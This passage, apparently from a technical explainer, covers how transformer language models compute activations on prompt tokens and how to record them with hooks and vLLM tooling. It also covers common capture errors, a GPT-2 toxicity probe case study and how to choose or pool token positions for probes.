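# Interpreting activations on prompt tokens in transformer language models

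## What an activation on a prompt token is

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are pieces of text, such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When a user sends a message, the model computes a series of vectors for each token, one per layer of the network, before it starts to produce an answer. These vectors are the activations on the prompt tokens. They hold whatever the model has computed about its input, such as the sense of an ambiguous word or the topic of a question. Researchers in interpretability, the field that explains neural networks from their internal computation, analyse these vectors to find out what the model has computed.

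### From a prompt to a grid of vectors

A language model receives a chat as one unbroken sequence of tokens. Software builds that sequence with a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, a model performs drastically worse when the markers differ from those it was trained with.

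Take the message "Which river bank flooded?" and suppose that every word is one token. A common template puts an opening marker and the word "user" before the message and a closing marker after it. Then come a new opening marker and the word "assistant", which tell the model that a reply is due. (Real templates also contain line breaks, which take up positions of their own. The grid below leaves them out.)

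| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer L | h(L,1) | h(L,2) | h(L,3) | h(L,4) | h(L,5) | h(L,6) | h(L,7) | h(L,8) | h(L,9) | h(L,10) |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) | h(1,5) | h(1,6) | h(1,7) | h(1,8) | h(1,9) | h(1,10) |
| Layer 0 | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) | h(0,4) | h(0,5) | h(0,6) | h(0,7) | h(0,8) | h(0,9) | h(0,10) |
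| Token | opening marker | user | Which | river | bank | flooded | ? | closing marker | opening marker | assistant |

Each cell is one activation, written as h(layer, position). The question mark at position 7 is the last instruction token, which ends the user's own text. The token at position 10 is the last prompt token. In templates that add nothing after the closing marker, the closing marker is the last prompt token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*), so these ten tokens would yield almost 900,000 numbers.

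The bottom row comes from a lookup table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Every layer above it contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation in a form that comes to this:

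```
h(0, p) = embedding of the token at position p
m(l, p) = h(l-1, p) + Attention[ h(l-1, 1), ..., h(l-1, p) ]
h(l, p) = m(l, p)   + MLP[ m(l, p) ]
```

Here l is the layer, p the position, and m the state between the two blocks. The equations omit the rescaling that current models apply to the vector before each block. Each block only adds to the vector, so h(l, p) is the sum of the original embedding and everything that the blocks up to layer l have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They prefer this name to the older "embedding" because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens too.

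That information arrives through attention. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update position p, the head takes the dot product of the query at p with the key at each position from 1 to p, divides each by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at p. The MLP block applies a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and another matrix multiplication to the vector at each position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation that makes one token's vectors depend on another's, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026)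 notes.

In column 5, the vector at layer 0 is the table entry for "bank", the same entry that a sentence about loans would use. In later layers, a head whose query at position 5 matches the key at position 4 can copy information from "river", and the MLP blocks can combine the two words into something closer to "edge of a river". Whether this happens, and at which layer, has to be measured. After the last layer, the model multiplies h(L,5) by the unembedding matrix to get a probability for every token that could come at position 6.

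The vector's contents can change sharply as it passes through the layers. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained a small 12-layer transformer and tested how well a linear probe, a simple classifier, could recover the previous token from the activation at each layer. The probe's loss (lower is better) was 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12. In the example, a trace of "river" in the "bank" column would be fairly easy to find two layers below the top and much harder to find at the top, where the vector has become a prediction of the next token. This change may happen at other depths in large models.

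### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The model fills in the whole grid for the prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. It then samples a token from the probabilities at position 10, appends it as position 11, computes one new column of activations for it, and repeats. This second stage, called decode, generates one token per step.

At each decode step, the new token's queries need the keys and values of every earlier position. The software keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. Qasim and colleagues put the cache at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3 4B. Generation adds a column for each new token without changing any earlier column, so the prompt's columns stay as prefill computed them.

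All the information in the cache is also in the activations. To compute a key or value at layer l, the model rescales the vector h(l−1, p) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, and it also rotates keys according to their position. Qasim and colleagues checked that the cache is redundant in six models of up to four billion parameters. When they removed the cache and recomputed everything, the models produced the same 30 tokens as before. Recording the residual stream at every layer therefore captures everything that later tokens can obtain from the prompt.

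### How a prompt activation can affect the output

An activation feeds the layers above it at its own position and, through them, the prediction of the next token. It can also affect later positions, which attend to the keys and values the model computes from it. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) show in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that training affects both roles. At each position, the gradient (the signal used to adjust the model's weights) combines a part from that position's own prediction error with a part from the errors at all later positions, and both parts act on the same vector.

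They also argue that the two jobs compete for room in the vector. Their modified transformer gives each job a separate stream, and at 1.7 billion parameters it lowered the validation loss by 0.068. A control model with the same extra computation but no separation lowered it by 0.048, so most of the gain may have come from the extra computation. It is not disputed that activations do both jobs, and this makes every prompt activation harder to interpret, because a feature in the vector may help predict the next word, a word three paragraphs later, or both.

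*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) separates two explanations for why a model would store information for later use. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features at one position because they will help at later ones, even if they are useless for predicting the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token happen to be the ones that help later.

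At "bank", the model predicts the token at position 6, but it discards this prediction because the prompt already has "flooded" there. "Bank" can therefore influence the reply only through attention from later positions. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so no position attends to the top layer's output, and h(L,1) to h(L,9) have no effect on the reply. The model uses its prediction only at position 10, to choose the first word of its answer.

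### What the causal mask implies

Attention at position p sums only over positions 1 to p. Because of this restriction, called the causal mask, h(l, p) is a function only of tokens 1 to p. The vectors at "bank" can therefore contain information from "river", which comes before it, but not from "flooded", which comes after. If the message were "Which bank of the river flooded?", the vectors at "bank" would be the same as in "Which bank failed?", because the two texts are identical up to that word. The model could disambiguate "bank" only at later positions.

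The first column is the extreme case because its token can attend only to itself. *BOS Summary* (2026) points out that its activations are therefore identical for every prompt that begins with the same token, and proposes a way to lift the restriction. An analyst can't find a prompt's topic in these activations.

Likewise, if a user pastes in a report and then asks a question about it, the question cannot change any activation on the report. Serving software relies on this. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a set of design notes for the open-source inference engine vLLM, describes storing the keys and values of a passage and reusing them for any later request that starts with the same tokens, without changing the model's outputs. If the question comes before the report, the report's activations can depend on it.

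*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a text. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the text came before the question and answer options, and 54.5% when it came last, about as low as with no text. They could repeat the options in either order, so the options had not been lost. Encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, showed almost no gap. When Ok and Lee kept the text first but blocked attention from the options to the text, accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the text-last score, so some of the drop probably comes from putting the models in a condition they never met in training. In the text-last order, repeating the options after the text raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

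Repeating a prompt can improve accuracy more generally. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven commercial models from early 2025 on inputs containing the whole prompt twice, with step-by-step reasoning off. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none, while padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The second copy leaves the activations on the first unchanged, but every token in the second copy can draw on the complete prompt, so the activations on the two copies are different things to analyse even though the words are the same.

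Analysts often read the activation on the last prompt token because that token can draw on everything before it. But the activation holds only what the attention heads have moved there, which may be little of what the prompt contains. Information may also arrive indirectly. In 29 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, attention covers only a window of recent positions, so information from far back has to travel through the other five layers or in stages. Not all language models use a causal mask. Ok and Lee found the order effect in FalconMamba, which has no attention but processes text from left to right, and almost none in Dream, which attends in both directions within a block of text.

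### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

A transformer applies the same equations and weights to prompt and reply tokens, regardless of who wrote them. Running a finished transcript through the model in a single prefill pass gives the same activations on the reply as when the model was writing it, up to rounding.

Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the effect of rounding by having a 14-billion-parameter model process 200 long token sequences both in one pass and token by token. The cached keys and values differed by about 1.2% in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and by 0.0004% in the more precise 32-bit format. The most probable next token was the same in every case. But when the model continued from the two versions, 166 of the 200 BF16 continuations diverged, typically after about 88 tokens, while none of the 32-bit ones did. Chodavarapu and Xu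 (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, likewise found that text generated with and without the cache always diverged in a 16-bit format and agreed in 32-bit. The 30-token check by Qasim and colleagues was too short to catch most such cases. A 1% discrepancy is probably harmless for reading activations from a transcript, but it is a problem for resuming the original run from the middle. Serving software can add further differences between prefill and decode.

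Prompt tokens, then, differ from generated tokens in their circumstances. First, a generated token is sampled from the model's prediction at the previous position, while a prompt token can be anything, including text to which the model gave almost no probability. Second, sampling uses the model's prediction at the last prompt position and at every generated position, but ignores the predictions at earlier prompt positions. Third, the model computes prompt activations before it generates any of the reply, so they may help predict the reply but cannot depend on it.

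These circumstances usually occur together, but not always. Developers sometimes write the start of the assistant's message themselves and let the model continue, which Hugging Face's documentation calls prefilling. Those words are part of the reply, but the model did not write them. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers return as part of the next prompt. The model wrote those words, but its predictions at those positions no longer determine which token comes next. A study that compares "prompt" with "generated" activations should therefore state which of these differences it is testing.

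### Three questions about an activation

An analyst can ask what information a cell in the grid holds, what produced the cell's activation, and what that activation causes. For a middle-layer activation at "bank", a probe might show that the vector distinguishes rivers from finance. Tracing the computation backwards might show that a particular attention head moved that information from "river". Replacing the vector with one from a sentence about loans (activation patching) would show whether the reply changes. Ferrando and colleagues sort the field's methods similarly, into those that decode information from activations and those that locate the inputs and components responsible for a prediction. Answering one question does not answer the others. A probe may detect the river sense at position 5 even if the computation at later tokens never uses it.

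## Recording activations layer by layer and token by token

During prefill, a model's software normally discards each activation once the next layer has used it, and keeps only the keys and values. To keep the other activations, analysts have to copy them while the model runs. They usually do this with a hook, a function they attach to a component of the model. The software calls the hook whenever that component produces an output.

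### The procedure

The analyst first applies the chat template, converts the result to token ids once, and keeps that exact list, because every later step refers to positions in it.

The next choice is the site, the point inside a layer from which to copy. The candidates are the vector that enters the layer, h(l−1, p), the output of the attention block, the state m(l, p) between the two blocks, the output of the MLP block, and the vector that leaves the layer, h(l, p). Each block also rescales its input, and these normalised versions are candidates too. All of these vectors usually have the same width, so a saved file doesn't show which one it holds, and a write-up has to state it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) states the site clearly, specifying the output of the whole decoder layer with its residual connections and ruling out the attention-only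 and MLP-only outputs by name. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 published methods that read or edit activations and found that most work at a similar site, just after the MLP block.

The rest takes a few lines. This pseudocode copies h(l, p) from a Hugging Face model:

```
ids   = token ids of the complete templated prompt
saved = {}

def make_hook(l):
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
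        h = output[0] if output is a tuple else output   # [1, tokens, width]
        saved[l] = copy of h[0] in CPU memory
    return hook

for l = 1 to L:
    attach make_hook(l) to the l-th decoder layer
run the model once on ids, without gradients
remove the hooks

for each layer l and position p:
    write l, p, ids[p], text of ids[p], saved[l][p]
```

The code runs a single forward pass and generates no text. If the analyst called the library's text-generation function instead, the hooks would fire again at every decode step and overwrite the prompt's vectors with those of the newest token. Saving the token text beside each vector is the quickest way to notice later that position 7 is a line break and not the question mark.

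### What the research libraries offer

Hugging Face's Transformers library can also return the residual stream without hooks. As *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes, the option `output_hidden_states=True` returns one tensor per layer plus one more, each of shape batch × tokens × width. The extra tensor is the embedding row, h(0, p). This option covers only the layer outputs, whereas PyTorch's hooks can capture the inputs and outputs of any module. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that these hooks can't capture a value computed in the middle of a module.

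Two libraries make the finer sites easier to reach. TransformerLens rebuilds many architectures in its own code, with a named hook point at each site. NNsight lets the analyst write ordinary Python that reads or changes a model's internal values, then turns that code into a graph of operations. It can run the graph locally, on the serving engine vLLM, or on large models hosted by a shared research service. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) compared these tools with his own library in October 2026 and found them far more expressive for research, because they can edit and patch activations as well as read them.

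Recording activations with PyTorch hooks or NNsight slows generation. Yu and colleagues generated replies to 500 requests on an H100 GPU while copying activations from seven sites per layer to CPU memory. Compared with plain Hugging Face, PyTorch hooks added 47% overhead on average and NNsight added 62%. Their own system, which copies data in the background, added 3.6%. The UK AI Security Institute's plugin *vLLM-Lens* reads one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model about 8 times as fast as Hugging Face and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, according to its developers' benchmark. They ran the benchmark on the cluster they had tuned the plugin for, and they add that a coming version of NNsight matches it on a single GPU. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, open-sourced the engine behind its service in August 2026. Lin (2026) presents it in *Introducing: interp-engine*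 as a fast, standardised alternative.

Plain hooks are enough for a few hundred prompts on a small model. Speed starts to matter when the model needs several GPUs or the dataset has many thousands of prompts.

### How much space the vectors take

The size of a recording is a simple product:

```
bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number × sites
```

For a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, saving one activation vector per layer at two bytes per number takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token, or about 262 KB. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 262 MB. Ten thousand such prompts take 2.6 TB if the analyst keeps every position, or 2.6 GB if the analyst keeps only the last token of each prompt. Saving in 32-bit format doubles these figures.

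Activations from larger models take up proportionally more space. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate 1.97 GB per site for 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, and 5.9 GB for the attention, MLP and layer outputs together. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* reports about 3 TB of stored files, mostly activations, and weeks to months of running time, mainly because saving the vectors slowed generation.

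Attention weights grow faster still, because each head has one weight for every pair of positions. With 32 heads per layer, the same 1,000-token prompt would need about 2 GB for them, eight times as much as the residual stream. Copying the activations can also become the bottleneck before the disk fills up. Prefill produces activations faster than any other stage. In a prefill-only test by Yu and colleagues, a small set of hooks added 13% to 32% overhead, while all 325 hooks, including those for attention weights, added 575% to 726%. The connection between GPU and CPU could not carry the data quickly enough.

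### Matching rows to tokens in a serving engine

Many analysts avoid the problem of speed by generating text first and recording activations in a separate pass. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generated text with vLLM, then ran the finished text through the model again with hooks attached. This works because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting activations at earlier ones. But the second program may compute slightly different vectors from the first, a mismatch that Schmitt-Ulms describes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* as a class of potential bugs. The method also doesn't suit monitors that must act on live traffic, because it records activations only after the text is finished.

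Capturing activations inside the engine raises a difficulty that the research libraries don't have. vLLM uses continuous batching, which mixes many requests in one forward pass to keep the GPU busy. Requests in prefill contribute many tokens, while those generating output contribute one each. By default, vLLM also splits long prompts into chunks and processes them over several passes. A hook on a layer therefore receives a single tensor with one row per token and no labels showing which request or position each row belongs to.

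Suppose that one pass handles three requests. A is the ten-token river-bank prompt from the first section, and the engine has already computed its first six tokens. B has a five-token prompt and is in the middle of its reply. C is a long prompt that has just arrived. (Real chunks hold hundreds of tokens or more.) The tensor has eight rows:

| Rows | Request | Positions, counted from 0 | What they are |
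|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A | 6–9 | end of the prompt; row 3 is the last prompt token |
| 4 | B | 7 | third generated token |
| 5–7 | C | 0–2 | start of the prompt |

A hook that treated the final row as the last prompt token would return the activation for the third token of C. The layout will change again in the next pass.

Undercurrent, the open-source library that Khatri describes, rebuilds this table at every step from the engine's scheduler. The scheduler knows the order of the requests, how many tokens of each it has already computed (c) and how many it has scheduled for this step (n):

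```
offset = 0
for each request r, in row order:
    for i = 0 to n[r] - 1:
        row       = offset + i
        position  = c[r] + i
        generated = position >= prompt_length[r]
    offset = offset + n[r]
```

For A, c is 6 and n is 4, so rows 0 to 3 get positions 6 to 9, and the offset rises to 4. For B, c is 7 and n is 1, so row 4 gets position 7. The algorithm marks this row as generated because B's prompt has five tokens. The offset rises to 5, and C takes the remaining rows. If the algorithm reaches an unknown request, it stops with an error, because skipping the request would shift every row after it and give the analyst plausible vectors from other people's tokens. *vLLM-Lens* solves the same problem with a list of row boundaries that vLLM keeps for its attention computation.

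### The fused-residual error

A hook that reads the right row can still copy the wrong vector. In Hugging Face's Llama models, a decoder layer returns h(l, p). In vLLM's version, it returns a pair, because the engine saves time by postponing each layer's last addition and merging it with the next layer's normalisation. The pair contains first the MLP block's output and then m(l, p), the residual stream before that output is added, so a hook must sum the two to get h(l, p).

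The pseudocode above takes the first element of any tuple, so in vLLM it would save the MLP output at every layer instead of the residual stream. The code would run without errors because the shape is right, and a probe trained on these vectors might work because MLP outputs also carry information. The mistake causes problems when the analyst labels the vectors "residual stream", or applies a probe trained on vectors from one program to vectors from the other.

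Khatri immediately adds the two tensors into a new one, because vLLM later overwrites both. When a model's layers return a single tensor, as in GPT-2, Undercurrent returns that tensor unchanged. It raises an error for any other form of output. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering models inside vLLM, reports the same two-tensor arrangement and edits the sum.

### Prompt positions that the engine never recomputes

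Prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values for a beginning that prompts share, which leaves a different kind of gap in the recording. The layers do not process the cached positions again, so an ordinary hook records no activations for them.

The number of missing activations depends on the cache's block size, because vLLM stores and reuses only full blocks of tokens. In an example from the vLLM documentation, blocks hold four tokens, and a 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier request. vLLM reuses two blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the other six. A hook on that request would return six vectors instead of 14. If the analyst numbered them from the start of the prompt, every position label would be too low by eight.

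A study that reads only the last prompt token can easily miss this fault. Even when the whole prompt is in the cache, the engine recomputes at least the last token because it needs the prediction there. The commentary *KV cache manager* quotes the line of vLLM's source code that enforces this. The study therefore still gets its last-token vectors, and someone will notice the missing ones only when requesting all positions. Datasets whose examples share a long system prompt are most at risk.

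There are several remedies:

- Switch the cache off for the whole server. Modular's *Prefix caching* gives vLLM's option for this as `--no-enable-prefix-caching`.
- Give each request its own `cache_salt`, a string that vLLM mixes into the identity of the first block. Only requests with the same salt share stored blocks.
- Ask for the log-probabilities of the prompt tokens. vLLM then ignores the cache and recomputes the full prompt, and the numbers it returns are useful for checking the capture afterwards.

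vLLM's built-in extraction takes another route. Since version 0.18.0 the engine can save activations itself, using machinery it already had for passing them to a small "draft" model that guesses several tokens ahead. A dummy draft model receives the vectors and, instead of guessing, puts them in a cache managed like the KV cache. According to Schmitt-Ulms, this makes extraction work with prefix caching, since the vectors for a shared prefix stay in memory along with its keys and values. He lists chunked prefill as compatible too, but the current documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, says that it is not and that users must disable it. By default the feature saves prompt positions only, in a file that holds the token ids next to the vectors.

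### vLLM Hook

IBM's plugin vLLM Hook combines these pieces in a tool for regular use. The analyst uses a configuration file to specify the model, the layers or attention heads, and the positions to record. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "worker" inside the engine then copies the vectors, and an optional analyser turns them into a result such as a probe score. Each request has its own settings, so the plugin can record activations for one request in a batch while the others run normally.

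The main change in version 1 of vLLM Hook, from November 2026, concerns CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays without going back to Python. Python hooks therefore don't run during a replay. Undercurrent requires the slower mode without graphs, while vLLM Hook records the copying of activations as part of the graph. It reserves a fixed buffer for each layer, works out before each step which rows belong to which request, and empties the buffers afterwards. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown during generation as small. The earlier version was much slower. At one request per second, Yu and colleagues measured a median wait for the first token of 152 to 252 milliseconds with vLLM Hook, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without it.

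Attention weights can't be copied directly from GPU memory, because serving engines compute attention with FlashAttention, which works through the keys in blocks and never writes the full table of weights to the GPU's main memory. vLLM Hook saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights of chosen heads later. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified FlashAttention that also exports every weight above a threshold.

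The plugin can keep all positions or only the last one. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* repository, last-token capture time does not grow with prompt length, and all-token capture agrees numerically with vLLM's built-in extraction.

### Common errors

When an analyst runs prompts of different lengths together in Hugging Face, the library pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which can cause indexing errors. If the padding is on the right, index −1 of a short prompt is a dummy token. If it is on the left, index −1 is correct, but every position counted from the start of a short prompt is wrong. Running one prompt at a time avoids the issue and is often fast enough when there is no text to generate.

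Tools number layers differently, which often causes off-by-one errors. Entry 6 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states is the output of the sixth layer, since entry 0 is the embedding. A hook on `layers[6]` captures the output of the seventh layer, and Undercurrent's "layer 6" also refers to that output. vLLM's built-in extraction and Hugging Face's list both number the last layer `num_hidden_layers`, but the vectors differ because vLLM saves the layer's output before the final normalisation, while Hugging Face returns it after normalisation for Llama-style models.

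Template errors change the input. If the analyst renders the template as text and then tokenises it with default settings, many tokenisers add a second start-of-text token, which shifts every position by one. If the analyst forgets to open the assistant's turn, the markers at the end are missing and "the last prompt token" is a different token. Some models also have a switch for step-by-step reasoning that alters the template, so it is good practice to set it explicitly, as the usage example for Cooney's *vLLM-lens* package does. Printing the decoded token list for a few prompts quickly exposes all three errors.

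### Checks that expose them

The most useful single test is to rebuild the model's output from the saved vectors. Desai and colleagues give the formula for the scores (logits) over the vocabulary:

```
logits(p) = W_out × Norm( h(L, p) ) + b
```

Norm is the model's final normalisation, W_out is the unembedding matrix, and b is a bias that many models lack. The analyst computes this for several positions and compares the result with the logits the model returned. If they agree up to rounding, the vectors come from the right site and belong to the right tokens. A fused-residual error gives entirely wrong logits, and a shifted row gives the logits of a neighbouring token. Normalising a vector that has already been normalised also causes a mismatch.

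The test covers only the top layer. For lower layers, an analyst can also save the outputs of both blocks and check that adding them to h(l−1, p) gives h(l, p).

A second test checks that Hugging Face and vLLM produce matching activations. Before each release of Undercurrent, Khatri builds two tiny models with random weights, a Llama with the postponed addition and a GPT-2 without it, and runs both on the same prompt in each program. The vectors at the first and last layer must match token by token to within a relative error of 0.001. Capturing the MLP output by mistake produces an error of around 1, which is far too large to pass. The tolerance suits the 32-bit format that Khatri uses, but BF16 needs a looser one because the rounding differences that Lorup measured exceed 0.001, so a correct capture could fail.

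A third test relies on the causal mask and takes almost no extra work. If two prompts begin with the same tokens, their activations on those tokens must match, apart from rounding. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a check of this kind in an experiment with pairs of prompts that described slightly different worlds. The argument depended on certain key vectors being the same in both prompts, and Sion verified that they matched to the last bit.

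It is also worth checking that recording activations doesn't change the model's output. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Hooks on the residual stream and the MLP block left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly in BF16, because they stopped the compiler from merging some operations. The difference disappeared in 32-bit format.

### A worked example: toxicity in GPT-2

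In a case study, Khatri ran the whole procedure on a laptop to test whether a comment's toxicity can be detected from a single activation in GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019. Khatri drew 2,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, half of which human raters had voted toxic, and used 1,400 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. GPT-2 has no chat template, so the last prompt token is the last token of the comment. Khatri used Undercurrent to record the residual stream at that token, then trained a logistic regression for each of five layers. Each regression scores a comment by a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in that layer's activation vector.

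| Layer (counted from 0) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AUROC | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.847 | 0.854 |
| Test accuracy | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.767 | 0.783 |

AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. Each run took about four minutes, and collecting activations accounted for nearly all of that. At one layer and one position, the 2,000 vectors take up about 6 MB in 32-bit format.

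Khatri saved the layer 6 probe with a small file recording its layer, site and position, and Undercurrent generated the live capture settings from that file. This prevents anyone from mistyping a layer number between training and use. A friendly comment about a recipe then scored 0.025, and GPT-2 continued generating, while an insult scored 0.991. The probe computed the insult's score during prefill, and generation stopped after one token, a line break, of the 20 allowed.

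The table does not show which layer is best, because the scores for layers 3 to 11 lie within about 0.015 of one another and Khatri puts the sampling error of a 300-comment test at roughly 0.02. Even the first layer reaches 0.816, which suggests that much of the signal comes from individual rude words, though the study has no text-only classifier for comparison. Khatri says the result is not a toxicity detector, because the model and the sample are small, the labels reflect the raters' biases, and he tested neither calibration nor robustness. He measured the overhead of probing only with GPT-2 on a CPU, where it was too small to distinguish from noise, and he makes no claim about GPUs.

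## Choosing which tokens and layers to read

A 32-layer model produces 330 activations for the ten-token river-bank prompt, counting the embedding row. Most studies read one position per layer, or an average over positions. The causal mask limits an activation to information from its own token and earlier ones, and the layer determines how much of the computation has already happened.

### Reading a single position

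Tokenisers split many words into pieces. If "floodplain" becomes "flood" and "plain", the activation at "flood" would be the same if "gate" came next, so the last piece is the first position that can represent the whole word. Similarly, the activation at "Bank" does not depend on whether "of England" or "of Ireland" follows, so analysts usually read the last token of an entity's name. For a sentence, they often read the closing punctuation mark, where models tend to store context.

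Information about a number or string is sometimes stored at the token after it, where an analyst who reads only the number or string would miss it. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", then replaced activations with those from a request for a shorter sentence. From about layer 4, replacing the activation at "-word", the token after the number, was enough to make the model favour ending early. When the prompt instead contained several random strings of equal length, the model stored the length at each string's closing delimiter.

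To study a whole request, the natural tokens to read are the last instruction token and the template tokens after it. The last instruction token can draw on everything the user wrote, but it differs between prompts. If most harmful requests in a dataset end in a full stop and most harmless ones in a question mark, a probe can learn to detect punctuation instead of harmfulness. Closing template tokens avoid this problem because they are identical in every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' activations at these positions must have arrived through attention. At the last template token, the model also predicts the first word of its reply, so the activation there may reflect the coming answer more than the question. Researchers have read harmfulness and refusal at different tokens in this stretch, and emotion at the colon after "Assistant".

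Analysts can also add tokens to the prompt. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appended a short suffix to the user's text before probing for malicious requests. With a probe that averages over positions, the suffix raised AUROC by 0.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. A suffix that only offered options A and B did about as well as one that named malicious intent, so the wording seems to matter little.

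### Pooling several positions

Pooling removes the need to pick one token. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the three common rules are:

```
mean:       score = (1/n) × sum over p of  w · h(l,p)
maximum:    score = largest  w · h(l,p)  over all p
attention:  a(p)  = softmax over p of  q · h(l,p)
            score = w · [ sum over p of  a(p) × h(l,p) ]
```

The mean suits properties that run through a whole text. With a linear probe, averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the scores, as the formula in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) shows. The maximum score suits a property that appears in only a few tokens, such as one insult in a long message, but a single stray score can decide the result. Some studies instead take the maximum of each coordinate separately, which produces a vector that the model never computed at any position. Attention pooling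 trains the query vector q together with w, so the probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains such a probe from three random initializations and averages the scores.

The best way to choose or combine token activations varied across these studies. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) probed Qwen3.5-9B for decisions about managing its memory, and the last token worked better than the mean at every intermediate layer where the study compared them. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), the mean worked better than the last token for the language of a text, which is a property of every word in it. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental content in company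 texts, and the coordinate-wise maximum was best for social and governance content.

The largest comparison, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), tested 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models of seven to nine billion parameters.

| Rule | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical (a window-based rule, the best of the 19) | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Randomly chosen tokens | 0.765 |
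| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| Named entities only | 0.738 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The last token did no better than randomly chosen ones. This is weaker evidence against last-token readouts than it seems, because most of the texts were passages cut to 300–500 tokens with no chat template, so the last token was whatever word the passage happened to end on. Pooling also mattered more for some concepts than the averages suggest. Six concepts were easy under almost every rule and five were near chance under all of them, but on those in between, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. The method for turning pooled vectors into a concept direction made a much bigger difference than the pooling rule, with a gap of 0.147 between the best and worst methods.

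### What an average contains under a causal mask

Under the causal mask, the vectors in an average depend on different amounts of text. In the river-bank prompt, the vector at "Which" has no access to the rest of the message, the vector at "bank" has access to "river", and the vector at "assistant" has access to the whole prompt. A token at position p of an n-token prompt can influence n − p + 1 of the n vectors. "River", at position 4, can influence seven of the ten, and "flooded" can influence five. Early text can therefore affect more of the vectors in the average, regardless of its importance.

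This has an odd consequence for contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under study. Suppose that two prompts of n tokens are identical except for the last token. Their activations match at every earlier position and cancel when the analyst subtracts one mean from the other:

```
mean(A) − mean(B) = [ h_A(l,n) − h_B(l,n) ] / n
```

On such pairs, the mean-pooled direction is the last-token direction divided by n, so agreement between the two is not evidence of robustness.

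One remedy is to average activations only over positions after the relevant text, such as the closing template tokens. Another is to repeat the text and average over the second copy.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Averages have a second problem. In most current models, the vector at the first position is far larger than all the others through most of the network. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured the length (norm) of the first token's vector in six models and found that it jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. A few coordinates account for almost all of this, and researchers call these extreme values massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how they arise:

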